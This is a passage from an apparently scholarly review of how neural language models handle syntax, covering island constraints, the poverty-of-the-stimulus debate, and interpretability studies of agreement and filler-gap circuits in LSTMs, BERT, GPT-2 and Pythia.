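| Noun with a relative clause as subject | 60.8 | 58.5 | 50.6 |

Surprisal rises down every column, although only the wh-questions can contain island violations. Chowdhury and Zamparelli attributed the pattern to complexity and position. Relative clauses are harder to predict than simple phrases, and a complicated phrase raises surprisal more at the start of a sentence than at the end. They confirmed the effect of position with long noun phrases in sentences without gaps.

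Wilcox and colleagues replied that the two studies differed in design. They objected, among other things, that Chowdhury and Zamparelli had used the probability of a question mark to detect an expected gap. This objection does not apply to the island sentences, for which Chowdhury and Zamparelli reported only whole-sentence measures. In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) made a better objection. A network could have learned islands correctly and also do poorly on yes/no questions for an unrelated reason, and a whole-sentence total cannot separate the two effects.

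The licensing interaction avoids much of the problem, because the complicated clause is present in all four versions and its added difficulty cancels out. Complexity could still reduce the interaction if it made the network lose track of the filler. The gender test counts against this, since other information did get through the clause. So does the wh-island test, in which the island and the comparison sentence differ only in "whether" and "that". However, the Wikipedia model's result on this comparison was not quite significant.

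### Islands with exceptions

In *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Chaves (2020) raised a different objection. Most islands have exceptions, and Chaves argued that nobody should credit a network with an island constraint until it has learned the exceptions too. For example, "Which shoes are you wondering whether you should buy?" is acceptable even though its gap is inside a wh-island.

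Chaves ran three experiments on the same two LSTMs, using the licensing interaction:

1. Relative clauses after "there is" or "there were" are not islands. People accept "This was the problem which there were many mathematicians who worked on". In such sentences the interaction was about 1.5 bits, compared with about 4 bits in simple ones, so the networks detected the dependency only weakly.
2. Some adjunct clauses allow gaps. In an earlier experiment, 38 English speakers had generally given higher ratings to gaps in clauses with "if" than to gaps in clauses with "because". Chaves took the five sentences with the highest ratings and the five with the lowest. In neither group did the networks' interaction inside the adjunct differ significantly from zero, so they treated all of them as islands.
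3. Negation can make a question odd because of its meaning, as in "How fast didn't John drive?". Adding "not" made no significant difference to the interaction in either network.

Earlier work by Da Costa and Chaves had also found that neither network reliably preferred the correct verb form when number had to carry across the gap. In "They wondered which lawyers I think you said were upset", for example, the verb must be plural because of the distant word "lawyers". Chaves concluded that the networks had probably picked up surface regularities, and doubted that any model could learn islands from strings of words alone, since so many exceptions depend on meaning and context.

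Wilcox, Futrell and Levy say that their study does not cover islands that arise from meaning, such as those with negation. The evidence on adjuncts is also thin. It rests on ten sentences, and even the five best averaged only 3.3 on a five-point scale. Chaves notes that linguists themselves long regarded adjunct clauses with a tensed verb as islands without exception, so it seems understandable for a network to make the same mistake.

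The number errors are harder to dismiss, because speakers' judgments are clear and the same networks handle ordinary agreement well. These errors suggest that a network can predict a gap without keeping track of what fills it.

Exceptions have since become a research topic. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), for instance, looks inside transformers to study how the content of a coordinated phrase determines whether it blocks a gap.

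### Could a child learn islands from what it hears?

The *argument from the poverty of the stimulus*, which goes back to Chomsky, starts from cases where people reliably acquire some piece of grammar that their experience does not seem to support. If a learner with no bias towards that grammar would not acquire it from the same experience, people must be born with something that leads them to it. Islands are a natural example, because speakers of a language mostly agree on them without being corrected, and similar islands appear in many languages.

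The second step was always the difficult one, because nobody could say what an unbiased learner would extract from several years of speech. In 2013, Pearl and Sprouse built a computer model that learned islands by recording which kinds of phrase lie between a filler and its gap. But the model needed sentences that someone had already divided into phrases, and Wilcox, Futrell and Levy point out that this left open how a child would learn to divide them.

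They proposed neural language models as a better test. The same kinds of network can learn handwriting or stock prices, so their design is not specific to language, and their weights start out random. They tested the two LSTMs again, along with GPT-2, GPT-3 and a 5-gram model. Assuming that a child hears about 11 million words a year, they estimated that the Wikipedia LSTM had seen as much language as an eight-year-old has heard, and Google's LSTM as much as an 80-year-old has. GPT-2 had seen about ten lifetimes of language, and GPT-3 about a hundred.

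All four networks learned the basic dependency and most of the islands, and the Wikipedia LSTM did about as well as GPT-3. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy concluded that the results were evidence against the poverty of the stimulus in this one area of grammar. They claimed only that the networks' predictions fit the right generalisation, not that the networks judge sentences to be grammatical or ungrammatical.

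### Gaps that rescue other gaps

In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) replied that these tests were too easy. They used two constructions in which a second gap makes an otherwise unacceptable gap acceptable.

The first is the *parasitic gap*. "I know who Ann's letter to will upset you soon" is unacceptable because the gap after "letter to" is inside a subject. Removing "you" creates a second gap, after "upset", and the resulting sentence, "I know who Ann's letter to will upset soon", is acceptable. The second is *across-the-board movement*, in which two phrases joined by "and" each contain a gap, as in "I know who Ann met yesterday and will upset soon".

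Lan and colleagues generated thousands of items from templates and tested seven models. The training text ranged from 8.6 million tokens (words or parts of words) of speech addressed to children to 402 billion tokens for GPT-J. In the first test, a model had to give a higher probability to the word that revealed the second gap ("soon") than to an object ("you"). GPT-3 did so in 40.9% of the parasitic-gap items and 71.6% of the across-the-board items. No other model exceeded 18.1% on the parasitic-gap items or 30.1% on the across-the-board items.

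This test may be unfair, because "you" is a very common word. In the second test, Lan and colleagues added versions without a filler and checked whether the filler increased the model's preference for the gap. The measure is again the licensing interaction, and a model passes an item if it is above zero. Suppose "you" has a surprisal of 4 bits and "soon" 6 bits after a filler, but 3 and 10 bits without one. The model fails the first test because 4 is less than 6, but passes the second because (4 − 3) − (6 − 10) = 5.

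GPT-3 and GPT-J scored convincingly high on the second test, but GPT-2 scored below 80%, and models trained on less text did worse. To test whether the training text caused the low scores, Lan and colleagues retrained a transformer on Wikipedia text with a few hundred simple examples of the two constructions added. The table shows the percentage of items it passed.

| Construction | Test | Original text | With added examples |
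| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parasitic gaps | First | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps | Second | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across-the-board movement | First | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board movement | Second | 56.7 | 97.2 |

The network could evidently learn from such examples when it had them, so Lan and colleagues thought it more likely that the original text contained too little evidence. If so, children must contribute something beyond the language they hear. They called this conclusion tentative because they had retrained only one model, once, and a better learner might learn from indirect evidence in ordinary text that this one missed.

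### The dispute in 2026

Both sides set out their positions in lectures on 23 January 2026. In *What can language models tell us about language?*, Futrell (2026) gave two replies to Lan and colleagues. The first was that theories of grammar differ on whether parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement involve anything beyond the basic dependency, so a model could fail on these constructions and still have learned the dependency and its islands. The second was that the results are not obviously failures, because psychologists would take the same pattern in human reading times as evidence that readers had formed the dependency.

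The second reply works for the larger models, whose preferences usually moved in the right direction, but not for the Wikipedia transformer on parasitic gaps, where the filler increased the preference for a second gap in only 14.4% of items. That model matters most for the argument about children because its training text was closest in size to a child's experience of language.

*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a newer model, judged parasitic gaps almost perfectly in English and well in Norwegian. A network can therefore learn the pattern, but GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any child encounters, so the result does not resolve Lan and colleagues' doubt that a childhood's worth of text is enough.

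The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Lan and colleagues accept that a good approximation of the whole pattern, learned from a realistic amount of text, would count against innate knowledge, and Futrell accepts that language models do not replace linguistic theories. They still disagree about how much of the pattern a model must get right and what its failures mean.

Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, raises a further objection that would hold whatever a model scored on a test. Katzir argues that a scientific explanation should minimise |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D:H| is the length of the data when described using it. Training a language model reduces only the second term, so nothing in training favours a simple rule. Futrell disputes this, arguing that large networks implicitly favour simple solutions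 even though nobody designs them to. If a model trained on a child's quantity of text mastered parasitic gaps, most people would probably accept that the pattern is learnable, but Katzir would still not regard the model as an explanation of how people know it.

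## What did researchers find when they looked inside the models?

From 2018 on, researchers also examined the activations of models that had done well on the behavioural tests. They usually started with agreement, partly to understand it and partly to try out new interpretability methods. They repeatedly found internal signals for the subject's number and could change them, but had much less success describing complete circuits.

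### Correcting an LSTM's errors

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had released. Each layer of an LSTM has a memory cell, which carries information from word to word. When the LSTM went on to choose the correct verb, a probe on the second layer's memory cell identified the verb's number with 91% accuracy, averaged over the words of the sentence. When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the probe's accuracy was 65%.

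The researchers then trained a separate probe for each position between subject and verb and tested every probe at every position. Probes trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, but probes trained on the words in between worked at each other's positions. The LSTM seems to represent number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form afterwards. An experimenter who used only the probe trained at the subject might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the information.

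In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The researchers therefore paused the LSTM just after the subject, made a small change to its activations, calculated to move the probe's output closer to the correct grammatical number, and let it process the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy on the sentences from Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on the nonce versions from 70.7% to 75.6%. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed.

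This procedure shows that the LSTM uses at least some of the information that the probes detected. It can't repair a model in ordinary use, because the experimenter has to know the correct answer for every sentence.

### Two units for long distances

Lakretz and colleagues looked for individual units that carry grammatical number in the same LSTM. They used *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what it contributes. They fixed one of the 1,300 units at zero, tested the network on agreement, restored the unit and went on to the next. If the network spread number information over many units, disabling one would make little difference.

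Two units had exceptionally large effects. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boys greet the guy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet the guy | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
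| The boy near the cars kindly greets the guy | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. To see how they store number, consider the rule by which an LSTM updates a memory cell:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate value

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1. At the subject, the unit stores a value that depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. If f then stays near 1 and i near 0 while the network reads "near the cars", the unit keeps that value and the attractor "cars" cannot overwrite it.

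Lakretz and colleagues also found a small group of "syntax units", whose activity reflects how many phrases are open at each word. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause with a verb of its own. Its unusually strong connections to both number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. This suggests that the network does more than remember the first noun, a shortcut that Kuncoro and colleagues had suspected. The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units, because disabling it alone had no exceptional effect, but disabling all the syntax units together reduced accuracy on sentences with attractors.

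Ten other units, the short-distance units, follow the number of the latest noun. They are enough for easy sentences, which explains why disabling unit 776 or 988 did not hurt performance on those. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-distance units nearly always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suspected interference from the short-distance units. *Under the Hood* had instead traced errors to the subject. The two studies may have examined different kinds of error, since Lakretz and colleagues wrote simple sentences from templates and *Under the Hood* applied its probes to sentences from Wikipedia.

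### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, if an activation identifies the word "boys", a probe can learn from it that the word has four letters, even if nothing later in the network depends on the word's length.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information that probes find. Their method has four steps:

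1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations, and compare its accuracy with the original.

Removing any directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations may do some damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

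| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe identified where phrases start far more accurately than the 59% it would have scored by always giving the same answer, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions worsened when information about the property was removed.

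The result for phrases is limited because, in this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. They also altered only the activations that BERT uses to make its final prediction, so it may have used phrase boundaries earlier in its processing. The method provides little evidence about grammatical relations, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as removing the information about those relations.

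Elazar and colleagues did not test agreement. To find out whether transformers use number information, other researchers had to change it and see which verb the model chose.

### One neuron at a time

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, did this for GPT-2 and two other transformers, using *causal mediation analysis*. They first changed the number of the subject in the sentence itself and measured the total effect on the verb. Suppose the correct verb is 50 times as probable as the wrong one after "the athlete" and 40 times as probable after "the athletes". The total effect is then

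50 × 40 − 1 = 1,999

The total effect in GPT-2 was between about 1,000 and 5,000 when subject and verb were adjacent, depending on the model's size, but it did not always increase with size. An adverb before the verb increased the effect, perhaps because adverbs signal that a verb is coming. A prepositional phrase or relative clause reduced it.

The researchers then left the sentence alone and gave one neuron the value it would have had with the other subject. The resulting change in the verb's probabilities is that neuron's *indirect effect*. In GPT-2, the layers in which neurons had large effects depended on the sentence:

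- When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects grew steadily towards the top layers.
- When anything separated them, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

Finlayson and colleagues interpreted these patterns as two mechanisms. Transformer-XL, a similar model, also showed both patterns. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, showed only the second pattern, in every type of sentence. The researchers also compared the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer and found that GPT-2 tends to use the same neurons for sentences with similar structure.

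GPT-2's two patterns only partly resemble the LSTM's separate systems for short and long distances, because the dividing line is in a different place. A single adverb was enough to produce the second pattern in GPT-2, whereas the LSTM could handle one or two adverbs without either of its long-distance units. A difference in where the effects occur is also only indirect evidence of a different mechanism, and changing one neuron at a time cannot show how neurons work together.

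### Making BERT choose the wrong verb

An intervention that only deletes information about number should leave the model guessing, so it gets about half the verbs right, whereas one that reverses the number should make it get nearly all of them wrong. Getting nearly all of them wrong is much stronger evidence that the model relies on the information. Hao and Linzen (2023) came close to that result with BERT in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*.

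They used the same repeated probing as Elazar and colleagues to find up to eight directions, b₁ to bₖ, that carry number. If an activation h has coordinates λ₁ to λₖ along these directions, the altered activation is

h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

Setting α to 1 erases the coordinates, and setting it to 2 reverses their signs. The strongest results came from using eight directions and α = 5, which reverses the signs and makes the coordinates four times as large in magnitude.

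The test sentences resembled "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with "is" masked. BERT preferred the correct verb 91.7% of the time. When Hao and Linzen altered the activations of every word in layer 8, BERT preferred the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. When they altered only the subject's activation, BERT still preferred the correct verb 57.5% of the time.

Some sentences contained a second clue. In "The author that admires the teacher is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that "author" is singular. Changing the subject's activation had no effect in such sentences, because BERT had spread the information over several words. In sentences without a second clue, changing the subject's activation alone in any of the lower layers brought accuracy close to zero. By the last layer, the information had moved to the position of the masked verb, and the researchers reduced accuracy to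 7.6% using a probe trained on that position.

Such a large push might have damaged BERT's activations in general. Hao and Linzen therefore made the same kind of change to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. When they changed eight random directions instead, perplexity rose by a factor of about 53. They also got similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights. However, their sentences all followed one template. They also point out that a failed reversal would not have proved that BERT doesn't use grammatical number, since the probes might have missed the relevant directions.

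### Features instead of neurons

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a large learned set. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns. The difference between the activations and the sum is called the error term.

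Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used four kinds of agreement sentence to test whether circuits made of features are smaller and clearer than circuits made of neurons. They worked with Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They estimated how much each feature and error term affects the choice of verb, kept those with the largest effects, and replaced everything else with its average value. They then calculated the circuit's *faithfulness*:

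(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form, and "nothing" means that every component has its average value. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, faithfulness is 0.75.

Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours the features, because a single error term contains everything the autoencoder missed at one place in the model. They left the earliest layers intact because features there tend to respond to particular words. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that the case against neurons is not settled.

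To get a circuit small enough to read, the researchers set a stricter threshold for agreement across a relative clause, which left 86 components. Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. The circuit for prepositional phrases was much the same, but the one for adjacent subjects and verbs overlapped less with these two, as Finlayson and colleagues had found with neurons. The relative-clause circuit is a plausible account of the mechanism, but its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning that it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb.

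Faithfulness scores can exceed 1, so they are not really percentages. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for feature circuits on temporarily ambiguous sentences. A score above 1 means the circuit has a stronger preference than the whole model, so some of the parts left out must work against that preference.

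### Ranking the methods

Most new methods had only been tested on their inventors' own examples. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven of them on the same 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from SyntaxGym. The tasks covered agreement, negative polarity items, filler-gap dependencies and other constructions.

Each item has two acceptable beginnings that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators" (is) and "The authors near the senators" (are). Each method produces one direction in the activations. The experimenters run the model on the first beginning but replace the activation's coordinate along that direction with the one from the second. They then measure how far the odds shift from "is" to "are". If the odds are 9 to 1 for "is" before the change and 9 to 1 for "are" after it, they have changed by a factor of 81, and the score is the natural logarithm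 of 81, about 4.4.

The methods differ in how they choose the direction. A probe chooses the one that best separates the two kinds of sentence. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation for one kind from the average for the other. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the only method trained on the outcome itself, since it adjusts the direction until swapping the coordinate produces the other word as often as possible. These are the average scores for the Pythia model with a billion parameters:

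| Method | Effect | Effect beyond that on arbitrary words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS comes first by a wide margin on the plain measure. The last column shows each method's effect minus the effect it achieves when the experimenters replace the two correct answers with unrelated words. On that measure, the linear probe comes first. The same was true of every Pythia model tested with 160 million parameters or more. Probes therefore did better than the warnings about them might suggest, at least when researchers used them to find a direction and then tested that direction by intervention.

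Arora and colleagues then used DAS to follow two harder constructions through training. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the fully trained model passes information about the negation from "No" to "that", then to "has", then to "landed", where it makes "any" more probable. Early in training, the information went straight from "No" to the end of the sentence. The intermediate steps appeared later, in distinct stages. The mechanism for filler-gap dependencies developed in a similar way but took longer.

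### The indirect-object task

While agreement served as a test for many methods, research on circuits had a favourite example of its own. It was the indirect-object task of Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple procedure gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that correspond roughly to these steps:

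- *Duplicate token heads* detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before.
- *S-inhibition heads* pass this on to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John".
- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of the researchers' sentences. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes a name about 35 times as probable. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. With only the circuit's 26 heads intact, the model still produced 87% of the original difference.

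When the researchers disabled all the name mover heads, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A smaller circuit without the backups was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have shown that they were missing.

A stricter test is to disable the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and check that performance drops by the same amount in both. The circuit passed when the researchers chose the heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the worst choice, they found sets of heads that made the two results differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original difference of 3.56. The circuit evidently leaves out other ways the model can do the task.

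The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra "John" in the same place did not raise it. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit. They compare their detailed study of one task to biologists' work on model organisms, and hope it will reveal patterns that occur more widely.

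### Later tests of the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the most studied circuit in any language model. They show that its faithfulness depends heavily on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model. The experimenter can replace an activation with zeros, with an average or with its value from another sentence, and can disable a whole head or only its connection to one other head. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, had described a circuit of connections but tested it by disabling whole heads.

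These choices determine what the circuit has to do. An average over sentences of the same form still contains information about their grammar, so the circuit has to supply only the right name. Zeros remove the grammatical information, so the circuit has to supply that too. Miller and colleagues conclude that a published faithfulness score partly reflects the experimenters' methods, which makes the 87% hard to compare with other circuits' scores.

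Automatic searches for circuits on this task have had poor results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how circuits that one such method found in GPT-2 scored on different versions of the sentences, where a score of 1 would match the whole model. A circuit found on sentences where "John" comes before "Mary" scored 0.12 on those sentences and −0.25 when "Mary" came first. No circuit in this comparison scored above 0.42 on any version. These scores are not for the circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand, but they show that the task does not have one obvious circuit that any reasonable method will find.

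The task's popularity has also made it less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name mover and S-inhibition heads from the published work and wrongly attributes that work to Anthropic. An AI system that names the right heads may therefore have remembered them rather than discovered them.

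### A circuit for verbs in GPT-2

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, applied the methods of Wang and colleagues to agreement. In the simplest version, GPT-2 small had to prefer "walks" to "walk" after a name such as "Alice". Africa ranked the model's 144 attention heads by their effect and added them one by one as long as accuracy improved. More complicated versions needed many more heads:

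| Version | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Whole model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular name | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural subject ("Alice and Bob") | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All complications together | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The 12-head circuit is weak evidence of a mechanism for agreement. All the sentences used had singular subjects, so heads that favoured any verb ending in "-s" would have done well, and guessing would have scored 0.50. With plural subjects, the larger circuit was barely better than guessing, even though its 125 heads are most of the attention heads in the model. Africa is sceptical of conclusions from the poorly performing circuits, because the search considered only attention heads and could miss those that matter only in combination.

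### Why agreement suited these methods

Agreement suited these experiments because researchers knew in advance that a successful model had to keep track of the subject's number, even though they did not know how the model would represent it.

Researchers could also change the subject's number without changing much else. Replacing "author" with "authors" gives another acceptable sentence with the other words in the same positions, so each activation from one sentence has an obvious counterpart in the other. This was harder for Wang and colleagues, whose sentences repeated a name. An average over those sentences would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice, so they had to write a second set with three different names.

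Islands are even harder to study. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, point out that mediation analysis relies on changing individual words, which is difficult when the acceptable and unacceptable sentences differ in structure. They instead trained classifiers to judge BLiMP sentences and measured how much each attention head in BERT and RoBERTa contributed. Related constructions, including several kinds of island, tended to depend on similar heads. This approach covers more of grammar, but because it requires extra training, its results are less direct evidence of how the original model predicts words.

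Finally, an agreement experiment produces a single comparison between two forms of one verb, so an experimenter can easily see whether an intervention had no effect, reduced the model to guessing or reversed its choice. But Finlayson and colleagues warned that their measures were designed for variables with two values and would be hard to extend to others.

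## Which findings extended to other constructions, languages and models?

A finding about one construction in one English model can extend to other constructions, languages or models, but each kind of extension needs its own evidence. For example, researchers have found that several transformers each reuse a few attention heads across many filler-gap constructions, but they have looked for this only in English.

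### Learning one filler-gap construction from another

Linguists group questions, relative clauses and several rarer constructions together because they all contain a filler and a gap. A language model might learn these constructions as a group, or learn each one separately from its own examples. With enough examples of each, it would pass the behavioural tests either way.

Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, tried to distinguish the two with a method called priming. They briefly trained five LSTMs further on 15 sentences of one kind and measured how much surprisal fell on 25 sentences of another kind. If a network represents the two kinds similarly, training on the first should lower surprisal on the second. For comparison, they also trained the networks on the same sentences with the words shuffled.

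Training the LSTMs on acceptable filler-gap sentences helped them with unacceptable ones, such as island violations, and vice versa. Both effects were larger than with shuffled sentences. The two kinds of sentence each have a filler near the start that leads the network to predict a gap, so the LSTMs apparently had some general representation of a filler that still needs a gap.

The researchers then tested four principles that linguists have proposed to explain which gaps are acceptable. If the LSTMs had learned a principle, sentences that fall under it should prime each other more than other filler-gap sentences do. This did not happen for two of the principles. It did happen for a third, but sentences that obey that principle and sentences that violate it primed each other even more strongly, so the LSTMs had apparently not learned to distinguish them. The fourth concerns questions that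 begin with a phrase like "which book", which people find slightly more acceptable in some islands than questions with "what". These questions primed each other, but that may be because they share the word "which", and the LSTMs assigned them higher surprisal than the versions with "what". Bhattacharya and van Schijndel acknowledge that the principles themselves may be wrong, in which case failing to learn them would not be a shortcoming in a network.

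*Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* approached the question by changing the training text. The researchers retrained the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues with 864 extra sentences. Half were clefts, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today", and half were similar sentences with no gap. They then tested it on clefts and on three other constructions:

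- embedded questions ("I know what Mary bought today")
- topicalization ("These snacks, Mary bought today")
- "tough" sentences ("These snacks are tough to buy here")

The original LSTM already linked fillers and gaps in every construction except topicalization, and retraining with extra clefts did not significantly change this. Retraining improved its treatment of islands in clefts and embedded questions, but in "tough" sentences the network no longer distinguished a gap inside an island from one outside it.

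This experiment left little room for transfer, since the LSTM had already learned the basic dependency in three of the four constructions. The fourth, topicalization, was hard to teach even with direct examples. When the researchers added 864 sentences for topicalization instead of clefts, the LSTM learned that a gap requires a filler but not that a filler requires a gap. It still gave "the cheese" a higher probability in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". It is therefore not very surprising that clefts did not help.

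### Moving a filler between constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked inside transformers instead. They compared seven constructions, using pairs of sentence beginnings like these:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked |
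| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked |
| Main question | Who did the man like | Did the man like |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked |

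The beginnings on the right need an object such as "him", and those on the left must not have one. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the activations that carries this difference. They trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. For example, they might take the coordinate along this direction from a question with "who" and insert it while the model reads "It was clear that the man liked". If the model then stops predicting an object, the question and the cleft share a representation of the filler.

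The researchers needed to rule out two other explanations. A direction might carry any information over a similar distance, so they tested it on subject-verb agreement. It might also make a full stop more likely, so they tested it on sentences such as "Yesterday the man ran", where the choice between a full stop and "him" depends only on the verb. In sentences with one clause, transfer between filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. They got similar results with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

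How well a direction transferred depended partly on whether the filler was animate and how common the constructions were. Changing "who" to "what" doesn't change a sentence's structure, but it weakened transfer even within a single construction. Directions from common constructions tended to work on rare ones, while directions from other constructions worked less well on common ones. The exceptions were relative clauses, whose directions transferred poorly even though they are the most common of the seven constructions, and topicalization, which is rare but gained little from other constructions' directions. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these two constructions resemble the rest.

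Directions trained on one-clause sentences only partly transferred to sentences with more clauses, such as "I know who the boy said the man liked". They worked on the first few words, which are the same in both kinds of sentence, stopped working around the first verb after "who" ("said"), and worked again by the second ("liked"). The model may therefore represent a filler differently while processing an intermediate clause.

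### Patching and the trouble with DAS

DAS learns its direction from training sentences, so the direction can pick up details specific to those sentences. Kumon and Yanaka therefore repeated the comparison with activation patching, which involves no training. They used the same seven constructions, eight contexts that license NPIs, and five models from the Pythia and Gemma 3 families.

For NPIs they measured how patching changes the probability of a single word. Take "any" after "No student has liked" (licensed) and after "The student has liked" (unlicensed). The experimenters patch one component in both directions and calculate

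score = ln [ (P(any | licensed) / P(any | unlicensed)) × (P(any | unlicensed, patched) / P(any | licensed, patched)) ]

Suppose "any" has a probability of 8% in the licensed sentence and 1% in the unlicensed one. If patching changes nothing, the score is ln(8 × 1/8) = 0. If patching swaps the two probabilities, the score is ln(8 × 8), about 4.2. If the probability rises to 4% in the unlicensed sentence and falls to 2% in the licensed one, the score is ln(8 × 2), about 2.8. Kumon and Yanaka measure only the probability of "any" because a word like "some" is acceptable in both sentences. For filler-gap dependencies, their score is equivalent to the one Arora and colleagues had used.

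They also included a control that has nothing to do with grammar. In "Paris is the capital of", the model has to carry information from "Paris" to the end to predict "France", and replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should change the answer to "Italy". The information travels about as far as it does in the other sentences. If the same heads mattered here, they would probably be moving information of any kind.

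In Pythia 1B, three heads in the middle layers stood out in all seven filler-gap constructions, two in one layer and the third two layers later. The capital-city sentences showed a different pattern. The steps also came in much the same order across constructions. Early layers process the filler, the heads pass the information to the verb, and later layers turn it into a prediction. A small set of naturally occurring sentences gave similar results.

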